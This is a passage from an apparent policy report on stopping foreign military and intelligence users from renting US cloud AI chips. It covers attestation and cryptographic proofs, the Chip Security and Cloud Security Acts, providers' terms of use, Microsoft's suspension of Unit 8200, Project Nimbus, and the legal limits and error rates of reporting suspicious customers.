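4. The chip calculates a hash of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the result. This signed statement is called remote attestation.
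5. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the manufacturer published. If they match, the customer releases the key to its data.
6. The data travel to the AI chip in encrypted form. The chip decrypts them internally, does the calculation and sends back encrypted results.

A hospital can use this to analyse medical records without trusting the cloud provider's staff, and a military customer gets the same protection. Providers weren't reading the code or data on rented machines anyway, but they do lose some measurements, because Nvidia turns off the chip's performance counters in protected mode. They can still see billing records, network traffic and power use, and the power probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested should still work.

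The slowdown from protected mode depends on the job. Zhu and colleagues found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) that it slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7% and had almost no effect on large models processing long texts. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the processor and the AI chip.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee et al., 2025) found that, with protection on, each training step across four chips took eight times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case, because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent each other. Nvidia says its Blackwell chips, which encrypt these connections in hardware, run at almost the same speed with protection as without it.

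Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken some of these protections, and in some cases they could also produce false attestations. A remote customer of a well-guarded US data centre can't touch the hardware, so its attestations are fairly trustworthy. But a reseller that owns the servers has the physical access it needs to hide what a customer is doing. Site security does little by itself to stop a remote customer, but it is quite important for anyone relying on attestation.

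### Proving a fact about hidden work

Attestation can also help the provider. A customer could agree to run a particular program inside the protected machine and let the provider see the signed hash. The provider would then know which program had started without seeing any of the data.

This could help with the remote access rule's exemption for recommender systems. An online shop in Hangzhou might agree to use a published program that trains only recommender systems. The provider could check the attestation, which would be better evidence than the customer's word that the exemption applies. The program would have to prevent the customer from loading other code later, because the hash covers only the code present at the time of measurement.

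The program inside the protected machine could also test the customer's work and release only the result. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for *Attestable Audits* (2025) that ran safety tests on an AI model and produced a signed score, while hiding the model from the tester and the tests from the model's owner. A similar program might search a customer's training images for military vehicles and report only whether it had found any. It would make errors, and a customer that knew how it worked could try to disguise the images. It would also have trouble distinguishing military work from that of an analyst who tracks military vehicles for a newspaper.

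Another approach, the zero-knowledge proof, uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It lets a party show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes.

Proving training is harder because training takes many steps. Abbaszadeh and colleagues, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model with only 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 104 days. The method is still far from practical for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

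| Fact to prove | Status in December 2026 | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine chip is running known firmware in protected mode | On sale | Under 7% for most language-model queries in the test by Zhu and colleagues |
| A virtual machine started with particular software | On sale, but the customer and provider must agree on the software | Mostly the cost of protected mode |
| A hidden model received a certain score on a hidden test | Prototype | Depends on the test |
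| An answer came from a particular hidden model | Prototype using zero-knowledge proofs | Up to 15 minutes for 13 billion parameters |
| A customer carried out a training step correctly | Prototype using zero-knowledge proofs | About 15 minutes for 10 million parameters |
| A customer did no other computing elsewhere | No practical method | Not applicable |
| Nobody will use the results for military work | No technical method | Not applicable |

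The last row matters most here, and better cryptography won't change it. A missile laboratory could prove exactly which airflow program it had run, but the proof would not show who received the results.

### Chips that enforce rules themselves

Some researchers have proposed chips that would enforce certain rules even against their owner's wishes. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, described two versions in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). In one, a chip needs a signed digital licence and stops or slows down when the licence runs out. In the other, a chip can exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody can combine many small groups into a large cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and colleagues, proposes a more flexible design in which a secure processor beside the AI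 chip would check the chip's work against rules that authorised parties could update.

Some of the necessary parts exist, including secret keys and signed firmware, but no major AI chip on sale in 2026 appears to enforce rules of this kind on how customers use it. The proposals are also better suited to limiting how much computing power customers use than what they use it for. A group limited to eight chips could still fine-tune a model on intercepted messages. A US provider can already switch off a machine it rents out, so a digital licence would add less in its own data centre than in a foreign one whose operator the US government didn't trust.

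### The Chip Security Act and the objections to it

Congress is considering a more modest requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in March that it had approved a bill against chip smuggling (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). Supporters then tried to add it to the annual defence bill, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed.

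*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it within days. The bill was not yet law when the article was published.

Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, had proposed a detailed version in June, which the negotiators may since have changed. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The department could accept location checks by landmark servers, periodic on-site audits, or another method it considered reliable, so the mechanism needn't be part of the chip.

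It could also accept regular statements from a US company that all its chips were accounted for, if the company kept them under continuous and secure control. A large US cloud provider could probably meet the requirement this way without installing anything new. Chips in the United States would be exempt.

Industry has several objections, starting with security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification would give attackers new ways into the chips and the systems that depend on them. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The general concern is reasonable, since any extra software with access to a chip could contain a flaw. But it is weaker for a simple exchange of signed messages, because recent Nvidia chips already hold secret keys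 and sign statements about themselves.

*The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. This overstates the protection, at least in Huizenga's text, which says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a lock that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs new hardware. The text does not forbid the department to require any of these under its other powers, which it leaves intact.

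A second objection is that the technology may not work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America reports that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company's new compliance programme as a shift from its earlier opposition to tighter controls.

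Companies also worry about losing business. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company that operates in Malaysia, who fears that the recent export rules could slow sales to honest customers and end up "vilifying an entire region". He would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

Foreign buyers may be less willing to accept a chip that reports to the United States. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied building any. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that tracking would help sales overall, because BIS could approve more exports if it knew where the chips were. Under Huizenga's text, the department would be asked whether it could relax some controls for chips with a security mechanism, but it wouldn't have to relax them.

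Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits, which could be announced in advance, and allows too much time before the requirements take effect. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection to announced audits is sound, because an operator that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

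Cloud providers may care more about another part of the defence bill. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that it would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Nvidia has said it supports giving the remote access rule a statutory basis. If Congress passes the bill and the requirement applies to access rather than to the movement of chips, it could cover chips in Virginia that today's rule does not.

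## Terms of use and suspending a customer

A contract can cover things that technical limits can't, such as who receives the results of a simulation. A provider that wants to keep out foreign military and intelligence work can include in its contracts a ban on that work, a signed declaration of what the customer will do with the machines, a duty on resellers to hold their own customers to the same terms, and a right to check on customers and cut them off. These terms determine what the provider may do once an ownership check, a metering mismatch or a newspaper report raises doubts about a customer, but they don't detect anything by themselves.

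US law requires a provider to stop only certain narrow uses, and usually only when it knows about them. A contract can cover more uses and let the provider act on less evidence. Suppose the aerodynamics laboratory in the earlier example signs a declaration that names its funders, describes its simulations and states that no arms company will receive the results. An analyst at the provider later finds a procurement notice showing that a missile maker is paying for the work. The false declaration is itself a breach, so the provider doesn't have to prove which calculation ran on which chip. But US courts can't easily reach a laboratory in China, so the main penalty for lying is losing the account.

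If the laboratory rents through a reseller in Singapore, the provider has no contract with the laboratory. The provider can require the reseller to collect the same declaration, hand it over on request, and suspend a user when the provider asks. The power to suspend one user matters most in practice, because without it the provider could stop the laboratory only by cutting off the reseller's whole account, including its honest customers, and would probably hesitate to do that.

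A provider could audit a customer that rents machines without reading its code, by asking for the grant agreement, recent invoices and the names of everyone with a login. It could treat a refusal as grounds for suspension. Because these requests are intrusive, a provider would want to reserve them for customers who have already given it a reason to worry.

### What the standard terms cover

AWS's acceptable use policy (2021) bars customers from illegal activity, violating the rights of others, and promoting violence, terrorism or "other serious harm". It does not mention armies or intelligence services. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* describes Google's policy in similar terms. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* is more specific, giving mass surveillance of civilian populations as an example of a prohibited use.

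The table compares the general terms for cloud customers, though large customers often negotiate their own.

| Provider | Military use | Intelligence and surveillance | Export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No specific ban, but a ban on promoting violence or serious harm | No specific ban, but a ban on violating others' rights | The customer answers for how it uses the service |
| Microsoft | No general ban, but a ban on inflicting harm on people or organisations | A ban on mass surveillance of civilians | The customer must follow US export rules |
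| Google | A ban on "high-risk" activities that could cause death or injury, with weapons as an example | No specific ban, but a ban on violating others' legal rights | A ban on uses that breach export law |
| Oracle | No general ban, but a ban on causing injury to people | No specific ban | A ban on uses that export law prohibits, with missiles and weapons of mass destruction as examples |

All four companies sell to the US military, which probably explains why none of them bans military customers outright. As a result, their terms add little to the law for the jobs described earlier. The export clauses would cover the hypersonic missile simulation, but the law already bars US persons from knowingly supporting it. Microsoft's surveillance term could cover a security bureau that matches faces across a whole city. A provider might argue that a model for recognising tanks breaks a ban on harm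 or weapons, but a customer could reply that it was only analysing photographs.

A clearer term would ban work for the military, intelligence or security services of D:5 countries or Macau, and for companies that make weapons for them. These categories resemble the ones in BIS's July 2024 proposals. A provider could add the term without waiting for BIS, and it would not affect the provider's work for the US and allied governments.

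AWS's *Global Export Compliance* states that providing cloud services, including rented machines, is not an export-controlled activity and that users are responsible for their own compliance. This follows BIS's 2009 opinion but is now an incomplete guide, because the remote access rule can require a licence for the chips behind the service. AWS's customer agreement makes customers "solely responsible" for how they choose to use the service, according to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. A contract can settle which party bears a loss, but it can't relieve a provider of its own duties to BIS.

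The agreement also forbids AWS customers to sell or transfer their login credentials and holds customers responsible for their end users. An intermediary that bought an account and passed the password to a Chinese university would break the agreement, whatever the university used the account for.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) can suspend customers for much more than the uses it explicitly bans. According to ConductAtlas' *Immediate Account Suspension Authority*, AWS may suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could create liability or may be fraudulent. AWS could probably use this right to cut off a suspected missile laboratory, since continuing to serve it could put AWS in breach of export law. The customer still owes any fees it incurs during the suspension.

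### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that several subscriptions to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, belonged to the unit. According to Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), the Israeli military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then checked them against its own AI systems for choosing airstrike targets.

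Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's Defence Ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds.

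On 6 August the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more detailed account. +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. It reports that in late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate area within Azure. Engineers from both organisations then worked together daily to build it.

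Unit 8200 could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but Azure let it store those of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the documents don't show how much of it belonged to the unit. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

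Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had never known about the surveillance. The Israeli military said it followed international law, and later denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* that executives worried that some employees in Israel had concealed information from the first review.

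The investigators did not open the unit's files. They used financial statements, internal documents, emails, messages and other records, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message to staff from Microsoft's president. These records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. They are good evidence that the military was storing a great deal of data there, but weaker evidence of what the data contained. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

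On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It reviewed the decision with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the military kept its other services. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services* (2025) reports that campaigners objected that most of the contract was intact.

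The unit had apparently moved its data by the time Microsoft withdrew the service. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries the *Guardian*'s follow-up, reports that the archive of calls held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions about this. Military officials quoted in The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* said the unit had backed everything up and lost no information.

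Microsoft published its final account in June 2026, and Covington's findings had not changed. The company promised better reviews before it signs national security contracts, periodic checks on whether a customer's work has changed, and more guidance for staff. It had also opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. It is reconsidering how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. This may be the most important of these changes, because an employee with a foreign clearance may know what a customer is doing and be forbidden to tell headquarters.

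The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation, and local media reported that several other managers followed. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) notes that the final account mentions none of this. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* describes a complaint in which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties alleges that Microsoft facilitated war crimes and obscured evidence of illegal data processing. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced a second legal warning to the company on 7 December over its remaining contracts.

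### What carries over to an adversary

The case shows that a provider can find enough evidence to suspend a customer without reading the customer's data. But Microsoft had unusually good records. It knew that the customer was the Defence Ministry, its engineers had exchanged messages with the unit for years, and the bill listed thousands of terabytes of storage. A shell company that rents one eight-chip server through a website would leave only a form and some invoices. The billion tokens of intercepted text in the earlier example would take up about 4 gigabytes, too little for anyone to notice.

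Even with these advantages, Microsoft's first review found nothing, and the company began a more successful one only after leaks from its own staff and the intelligence unit. People inside a Chinese weapons laboratory are much less likely to talk to a foreign newspaper, so a cloud provider would have to rely on tender records or a warning from US intelligence agencies instead.

Microsoft suspended Unit 8200 under a rule against mass surveillance of civilians, which it says it applies in every country. That rule could also cover mass surveillance by a Chinese or Russian security service, but not missile simulations or work on drones that recognise tanks. US law didn't require Microsoft to suspend Unit 8200, but it does prohibit providers from knowingly supporting Chinese military intelligence without a licence. This makes it easier to decide to suspend such a customer once the provider has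 the evidence.

Microsoft was willing to review the suspension with the customer, which was a reasonable courtesy to a government it meant to keep working with. With an adversary, a provider should at least freeze the account before discussing a suspension, because a hostile intelligence service would use advance notice to copy its models and delete its files.

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, warns that if companies cut off security agencies more often, the agencies may stop relying on private providers, especially foreign ones. That is a drawback when the agency belongs to an ally, but driving an adversary's agency off US clouds is the purpose of the guardrail. Berger also asks which services a company should cut off, since an agency that loses its cloud storage may still use Word and Excel, and recommends publishing clear policies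 in advance. This advice applies to adversaries too, because a provider with a written rule is less likely to make exceptions for a profitable customer.

### Project Nimbus and the power to say no

Google and Amazon reportedly accepted a contract that would have prevented them from doing what Microsoft did. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military, for an initial seven years. In October 2025 the same three news organisations reported on leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a final version of the contract.

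According to The Wire, which republished +972's account, the contract prohibits the companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. They would face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they did. A Finance Ministry analysis says Israel may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. A government memo says the companies agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract.

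The contract also reportedly requires the companies to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court makes them hand over Israel's data under a gag order. They would signal this by paying Israel a sum based on the country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Israeli officials noted that this might conflict with US law.

Google answered that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract and that "nothing has changed". It denied evading its legal obligations. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around confidentiality orders, doesn't discuss customers without their consent, and has no "visibility into their workloads". Neither company said whether it had ever used the payment code. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless, and it declined to disclose the terms.

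Google's answer and the leaked documents may both be accurate. *The Intercept* had reported in 2024 that Nimbus runs on an "adjusted" set of policies agreed between Google and Israel, so Google could correctly say that a policy governs the contract even if it isn't the one on its website. Outsiders therefore need to see the signed contract to know whether a provider can suspend a large customer.

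No contract can authorise a provider to break US export law, so a Chinese customer couldn't obtain the same protection for work that the law forbids. But it could negotiate a contract that stops the provider from suspending it on suspicion, or for military work that the law doesn't forbid. Companies that rent tens of thousands of chips have the bargaining power to ask for this. A provider can guard against it by making its national security terms override every other agreement with the customer, and BIS could require such a clause as a condition of its licences.

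### Making a suspension work

To suspend a customer, a provider needs a contract term that prohibits the use and evidence that it may lawfully examine. Its contracts should say that it can investigate a breach using billing records, login records, traffic volumes and its own staff's correspondence, and that it can ask for documents. Otherwise the customer may argue that the investigation broke the agreement. The people who decide whether to suspend the customer should work outside the sales team and the customer's country, given the doubts about what Microsoft's Israeli staff had disclosed. Whether the provider may then give its findings to the US government is a separate legal question.

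The provider also has to be willing to lose the revenue. Microsoft estimated in 2023 that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and it acted only after employees protested and 60 investors demanded a review. Revenue should matter much less with small military customers. One of Northwestern Polytechnical's seven-month contracts, for example, was worth about $63,000. But at an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, the 60,000 chips that ByteDance may be renting in the United States would bring in about $1.6 billion a year, and a provider would want very strong evidence before giving that up.

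The Unit 8200 case is least encouraging on speed. Microsoft announced the suspension 50 days after the *Guardian*'s article. In that time, the eight-chip server in the earlier example could have fine-tuned its model on intercepted messages 32 times. A customer could also copy a finished 70-billion-parameter model of 140 gigabytes in about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second. An older version of AWS's service terms gave customers two business days to remove most prohibited content before the company stepped in, which would be more than enough time to move the model elsewhere.

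A provider can act faster if it separates a temporary freeze from the final decision. After a credible warning, it could stop the customer from adding machines and block large outgoing transfers, then ask for an explanation. Unit 8200's transfer would have been easy to spot, because moving 8,000 terabytes in a week requires an average speed of more than 100 gigabits a second. The freeze also preserves evidence. If the customer can't explain its activity within a day or two, the provider switches off the machines, which takes minutes.

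The freeze will sometimes hit an innocent customer. A hospital that can't get its results out for two days could suffer serious harm, so the provider needs someone senior on call to review each case and a quick way to lift the freeze. The provider could also reserve automatic freezes for customers whose ownership or funding has already raised doubts, and require a person to approve the rest.

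## Reporting suspicious customers

A provider that has suspended the aerodynamics laboratory holds evidence the US government would probably want, such as a false declaration about funding, invoices and a list of logins. The laboratory can apply to another provider the same day, but the first provider may not be free to tell the government what it knows. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, limits what companies that store or process data for the public may disclose about their customers. In 2011 a federal appeals court held in *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* that the law also protects foreign citizens, so a Chinese customer can probably rely on it.

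### What a provider may tell the government today

The Act separates content from account records. Content means what a customer sends or stores, including messages, files and code. According to Civic Source's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, a provider may not knowingly divulge content to "any person or entity" unless an exception applies. The ban also covers material created by processing what the customer sent, which probably includes a model trained on uploaded photographs.

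Account records are the other information a provider has about a customer, such as its name, payment details, login times and chip-hours. Power readings from a customer's machines probably count too. The Act stops a provider from volunteering these records to the government, but not from giving them to a private company.

| Reason for disclosure | Content | Account records |
|---|---|---|
| The customer consents | Allowed | Allowed |
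| The provider is protecting its own rights or property | Allowed | Allowed |
| Someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury | Allowed, to the government | Allowed, to the government |
| The provider came across apparent evidence of a crime by accident | Allowed, to law enforcement | No such exception |
| The government uses legal process | Usually needs a warrant | A subpoena is enough for basic details |
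| The provider wants to warn another company | Not allowed without one of the reasons above | Allowed |
| The provider merely suspects military use | Not allowed | Not allowed, if the recipient is the government |

The exceptions don't fit military work well. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, limits the emergency exception to dangers that require disclosure "without delay". That might cover an intelligence unit choosing targets for tomorrow's airstrike, but not simulations for a missile that will fly in five years. The exception for material found by accident wouldn't cover a provider that opened a customer's files to look for missile designs.

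Getting customers' consent is more promising. When customers sign the declaration of purpose, a provider could have them agree that it may report suspected breaches to BIS. The provider should ask for a separate signature for this, because a court might not accept a sentence buried in the standard terms as consent.

Without consent, the provider could still send BIS a public procurement notice, as long as it didn't reveal that the laboratory was a customer. It could probably also report an applicant it had turned away, because the Act protects only subscribers and customers. BIS can use a subpoena to get the laboratory's name, address, login times and means of payment, but it would need to suspect the laboratory already to know whom to ask about.

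The law is less clear for managed AI services. The ban on disclosing processed content applies to providers that may open the content only to store or process it. An AI company whose terms let it read requests for other purposes, such as improving its models, might fall outside the ban.

### The Cloud Security Act

In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, proposed a new exception. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a release from Gottheimer's office.

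According to its official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) would amend the exceptions for content as well as those for account records. The bill concerns "specified foreign entities", apparently a category from the tax code. That category includes companies on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, and most organisations based in or controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would cover the university laboratory but not an independent reseller in Singapore.

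An exception would protect a provider from liability under the Stored Communications Act, but it would not by itself defeat a claim for breach of contract or under a foreign privacy law. It also would not require anyone to report. Moolenaar said the bill would "require" companies to verify their users' identities, but its official title mentions only exceptions for notifications, and Gottheimer's office describes the reports as voluntary.

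Moolenaar's description better fits Gottheimer's earlier January draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). That draft would have required providers to verify foreign customers and to notify US intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency whenever an entity associated with a specified foreign entity was using their rented machines. Providers would have had to give notice even if they suspected nothing, so they would have reported a Shanghai games studio as well as a missile laboratory.

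The June bill went to the House Judiciary Committee and apparently was still there in early December. It doesn't seem to be among the July floor amendments to the annual defence bill listed in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends unless both chambers pass it first.

### Voluntary reports and the 2024 duty

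The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to report some AI training by foreign customers. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, a provider would have had 15 days to report after learning that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The report would have covered the customer's identity, contact details and means of payment. Allison and Triolo add that it would have included the expected computing power, the start and finish dates, and any security breaches that could have exposed the model.

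A reporting requirement like this gives the government comparable information from every provider, including those that would rather not investigate their customers. But this one depended on the model's size and capabilities, so the laboratory's use of 64 chips would not have triggered it. A provider can voluntarily report a job of any size, but it has to be willing to lose the customer and may be admitting that it broke the law itself. BIS generally reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations, which makes voluntary reporting somewhat easier.

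The proposal also seemed to require reports that the Stored Communications Act forbids. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, supported the aim of stopping malicious cyber activity but said that the reports would "compel violations" of the Act. Two software industry groups, SIIA (2024) and BSA, raised the same objection. It is a strong one, because a regulation can't normally override a statute. A future reporting duty would be much safer legally if Congress passed an explicit exception.

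Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring a provider to file a report whenever it suspends a customer for suspected military or intelligence work. Most honest customers would never be reported. But a provider could avoid reporting by never suspending anyone.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, 20 of them linked to a foreign military, and a screen that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The screen would flag 18 of the military customers and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 1.8% of flagged customers would be real cases. The share is this low, even though the screen is accurate by most standards, because innocent customers outnumber military ones by about 5,000 to one.

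The provider can improve on this with a second check before it reports anyone. An analyst might search Chinese tender records and academic papers for links between the customer and weapons makers. Suppose this search catches 80% of the real cases that reach the analyst and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones.

| Customers remaining | Linked to a military | Innocent | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
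| All customers | 20 | 99,980 | 0.02% |
| After the first screen | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
| After an independent second check | About 14 | About 20 | 42% |
| After a second check that mostly repeats the first | About 14 | About 500 | 3% |

The last row shows why the second check has to be independent of the first. If the first check is for Chinese owners and internet addresses, and the second is for senior staff who studied in China, the games studio will probably fail both. The table is based on the assumption that such a second check wrongly flags half of the innocent customers who failed the first. Searching for defence contracts instead avoids this problem.

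At two hours a customer, checking all 1,018 would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of one analyst's time. A large provider could easily staff that. But about six of the 20 military customers would get through, compared with two after the first screen alone.

A list on which 42% of the names are real cases seems good enough to send to BIS, but it doesn't justify permanently closing every account on it. All these rates are invented, and the first screen would probably catch fewer than 90% of customers who are trying to hide. If it caught only half of the 20, the final list would have about eight real cases and 20 false ones.

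### What happened with banks' reports

US banks have to file a suspicious-activity report, usually within 30 days, when they see signs of money laundering or certain other crimes. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) counted about 4.6 million of these reports from financial institutions in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day.

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of the institutions' reports. That figure understates the reports' usefulness, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The group also has an interest in showing that the system is wasteful. Still, a bank can be penalized for failing to report and risks very little by reporting too much, so it has a reason to file when in doubt. A cloud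 provider under the same rules would probably send BIS all 1,018 names and leave the second check to the government.

The law shields banks from lawsuits over their reports and forbids them to tell the customer about a report. Both protections would be worth copying. Commerce's 2024 proposal, by contrast, defines a customer-identification programme to include notifying customers about the disclosure of their identifying information (AGORA's copy of the text, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024). That is reasonable for routine records, but it would warn a military customer to move its files.

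### Warning other providers

The Stored Communications Act is less strict about warnings between companies. According to PolicyRisk's summary, its exceptions allow providers to disclose account records to "non-governmental persons". A provider that has suspended the laboratory could therefore tell its competitors the laboratory's name, the reseller it used and the reason for the suspension, but not the contents of its files. Commerce's proposal would also have exempted threat information shared with other US providers from its limits on third-party access.

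Contracts, foreign privacy laws and antitrust law may be stricter. Allison and Triolo estimated in 2024 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented machines. If just those three shared information about suspicious customers, they would cover much of the market, but a mistake could shut an innocent company out of most of it.

Providers should therefore share only cases that still look suspicious after the second check. If they shared every first-stage alarm, about 1,000 innocent customers of one provider could have trouble renting from any of them. A warning should include the evidence and an expiry date, and each provider should decide for itself whether to serve the customer. Customers also need a way to correct errors, which is difficult if nobody is allowed to tell them about the warning. An independent reviewer could help by checking the warning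 against the customer's documents.

Warnings that list only names won't stop the laboratory from renting chips again through a new shell company. Payment accounts, directors and contact details are harder to replace all at once, so warnings should include them where the law allows. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips need to take part too, or the laboratory can rent from one of them instead.

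US banks share information about suspected money laundering under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects them from liability if they follow its conditions. Cloud providers would probably share much more information if Congress gave them similar protection.

### What the government would have to share

Reporting will work poorly if information goes only to the government. A provider rarely finds out which of its suspicions were correct, so it can't tell whether its screening catches 90% of military customers or 10%. BIS could help by telling providers which reports were useful, even with only a yes or no several months later.

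The government also knows about front companies that no provider could identify from public records. Under section 314(a) of the same law, FinCEN can send banks the names of suspects and ask whether they have matching accounts. BIS could similarly ask cloud providers about suspected military fronts, but it would need a subpoena or an exception from Congress to get their records. Some names would reveal an intelligence source if they leaked. The government could share those only with a few provider employees who have security clearances, but they would need a way to act on a name without telling their colleagues why.

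The government may also want an account to stay open so that it can watch the customer. But a US person who knowingly continues to support military-intelligence work needs a licence. The provider should insist on written authorisation from BIS before it agrees, because an informal request from an intelligence officer wouldn't be enough.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Civil-liberties groups have reason to worry about voluntary reports as well as compulsory ones. If providers can hand over whatever they find suspicious, the government may get information for which it would otherwise need a warrant. The Cloud Security Act increases this risk because it covers customers' content. Most useful evidence about a military customer concerns who it is, who pays it and how it connects, so an exception limited to account records would achieve most of the Act's purpose. If those records justified further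 investigation, investigators could ask a judge for access to the content.

Congress could also limit what agencies do with the reports. H.R. 7901, a surveillance-reform bill in the U.S. House, has a section on minimisation standards for voluntary disclosures. Such standards generally restrict how much information an agency may keep and share. Without them, the 20 innocent customers on the final list might stay in a government database for years.

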